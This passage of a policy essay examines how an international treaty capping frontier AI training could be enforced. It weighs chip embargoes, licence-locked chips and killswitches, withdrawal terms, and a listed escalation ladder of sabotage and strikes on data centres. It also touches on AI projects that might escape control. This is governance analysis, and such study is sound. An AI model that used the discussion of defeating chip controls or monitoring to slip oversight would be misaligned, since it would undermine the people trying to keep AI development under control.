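Stopping chip deliveries would work slowly, because a data centre can keep running on the AI chips it already has, which last a few years. Three years is enough time for ten doublings at METR's rate. To keep members from stockpiling before they break the rules, the draft would let the council cap the number of chips that factories make each year.

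Smuggling is a further problem. Gomes cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, that would buy about 5,000 chips, which together could pass the draft's limit in six days. The Chinese company DeepSeek also built its R1 model under American export controls, and said it rivalled leading models at a fraction of their cost.

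Controls may still be useful despite these two examples, since the smugglers were caught and 5,000 chips would need almost two months to do 10²⁵ calculations. A cut-off would probably work well against a small country that imports all its chips, but China already makes some of its own. Cutting off the United States would require Taiwan to stop supplying chips and the Netherlands to stop supplying the machines that make them, and both countries depend on American military support.

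A cut-off would also hurt hospitals and businesses that had nothing to do with the violation, much as the embargo on Iraq hurt civilians. Gomes argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored models. An agency could offer the country's hospitals and businesses computing time at monitored data centres abroad, though they would then depend on a foreign government's goodwill.

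### Chips that stop without a licence

Sanctions depend on customs officers in many countries, but a chip could enforce a penalty by itself. Manufacturers would build in a lock that checks for a digital licence that expires after perhaps 30 days. The United States and China would both have to sign each renewal. If either refused, the chip would stop working when the licence ran out.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes this as states holding the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and considers it better than relying on sanctions or the Security Council. But Finke's plan assumes that the locks will not exist. Without them, Finke expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

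In the main text of their draft, Scher and colleagues write that the council might be able to disable chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance, but only if both members agree. In their notes, they suggest that the two countries could instead install "mutual killswitches" or require joint licences. Either government could then act alone, so a violator could not veto the penalty.

Today's chips are not secure enough for this. Based on a 2024 study, Scher and colleagues expect that controls a capable state could not easily defeat will take two to five years to develop. Adding them to existing chips might take another year or two. The owner would also hold the chips and could try to break the controls in secret. If it succeeded, other countries would go on trusting controls that no longer worked.

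Governments may also decide that effective locks are too dangerous. Each would be giving a rival the power to shut down services that its own economy depends on, and a hacker who stole the signing keys might gain the same power. A cautious government would want a reserve of unlocked chips, which would itself be a violation.

A limited penalty might be easier to accept. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If a refused licence only slowed those connections, a hospital's software could keep working while large training runs stopped. This penalty would be less useful against a company whose existing models could already do AI research, because the company could make progress just by running them.

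### What a state must give up when it leaves

The NPT lets a state leave on three months' notice and keep its nuclear plants. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, copies the NPT's "extraordinary events" clause but extends the notice to six months. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, or make them permanently inoperable, under international supervision.

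These terms cover everything a state owns, so they would close the gap that North Korea used. Goldschmidt's resolution on withdrawal would not have covered the reactor that North Korea built itself.

But a government that leaves in order to build a forbidden model has no reason to give up the machines it needs. With 100,000 chips, it could exceed the draft's limit on the day it gave notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea. Among other things, they suggest putting important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. The United States would have to move much of its computing power abroad before any dispute arose, and the host countries would gain a great deal of influence over it.

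Finke recommends only four months' notice, so that members can respond in time if a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to catch up with them and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months. A member that had to wait a year before responding could fall behind, so it might refuse to join or might cheat.

Giving long notice and surrendering equipment is therefore safe for a member only if someone else will stop the outsider. In the MIRI draft, the other members would do so, by force if necessary.

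### Sabotage and strikes

Under the UN Charter, states may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. The MIRI draft would let any member act on "credible evidence" that a state or company, inside or outside the agreement, was working on superintelligence in breach of the limits. The member could hack the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

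This avoids the veto, but it also means nobody has to check the evidence before an attack. The council would review each attack afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States or China could block criticism of its own strike. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the Charter recognizes self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Countries outside the agreement would not have consented to these rules.

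Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would rely on the threat of force without waiting for a treaty. They think that states will break any moratorium that has no force behind it. Their alternative is "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power expects its rivals to disable any project that might give it dominance or escape control. They describe a series of increasingly severe steps:

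1. Spy on the developers.
2. Secretly damage the project, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with hackers.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power plant.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Large data centres are hard to hide, and building one underground could take three to five times as long as a normal project. They also expect the threat of bombing to make governments more willing to accept inspections, which a country could use to show that its data centre was only running ordinary services. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 under the threat of an American invasion, which gives this argument some support.

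*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the arrangement would be stable only if both sides could see enough of each other's projects and had the means to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence but warns that better security could make sabotage impossible. That would leave missile strikes as the only threat, a dangerously unstable situation.

The nuclear record also suggests problems with military strikes and sabotage. The danger to Seoul helped deter the United States from bombing North Korea's nuclear plants in 1994. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a country with nuclear weapons. Sabotage is less risky but may achieve less, since Iran kept adding centrifuges after the Stuxnet attack.

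Bombing a data centre would destroy its chips, but a copy of the model, which matters more, could survive elsewhere, as Iran's uranium probably did. The attacker could also be wrong about what the chips were doing, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

### Companies and violations that nobody can undo

The main suspects in nuclear cases were governments, but a company could break an AI agreement without its government's approval. That would be easier to handle in one respect, because the government could send in the police. The MIRI draft requires members to stop and report any illegal training run they discover on their territory, and to punish people who do forbidden research.

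Acting on a violation becomes much harder if the government supports the company or needs its technology for military purposes. None of the states that the IAEA's Board reported to the Security Council had a veto there. The United States and China both have one, so an AI agency could face this problem in its first serious case.

An AI agency's failure might also have worse consequences than the IAEA's. North Korea's bomb was a serious defeat for the NPT, but other governments could still try to limit its arsenal and deter it from using the weapons. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, so they argue that nobody can be allowed to build it "even once". By that standard, a system with the IAEA's record would be a failure, because one of the eight states under investigation went on to build a bomb.

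People disagree about whether superintelligence is that dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and argue that even this risk would justify a halt. A sceptic could answer that such an uncertain estimate is a poor reason to bomb another country, especially if doing so could start a nuclear war.

If they are right about the danger, though, punishment after the fact has little value except as a deterrent, because sanctions cannot recall a model that somebody has already copied. An agency would have to rely mainly on measures taken before training begins, such as joint approval by American and Chinese inspectors, who can refuse a run only at a data centre they know about.
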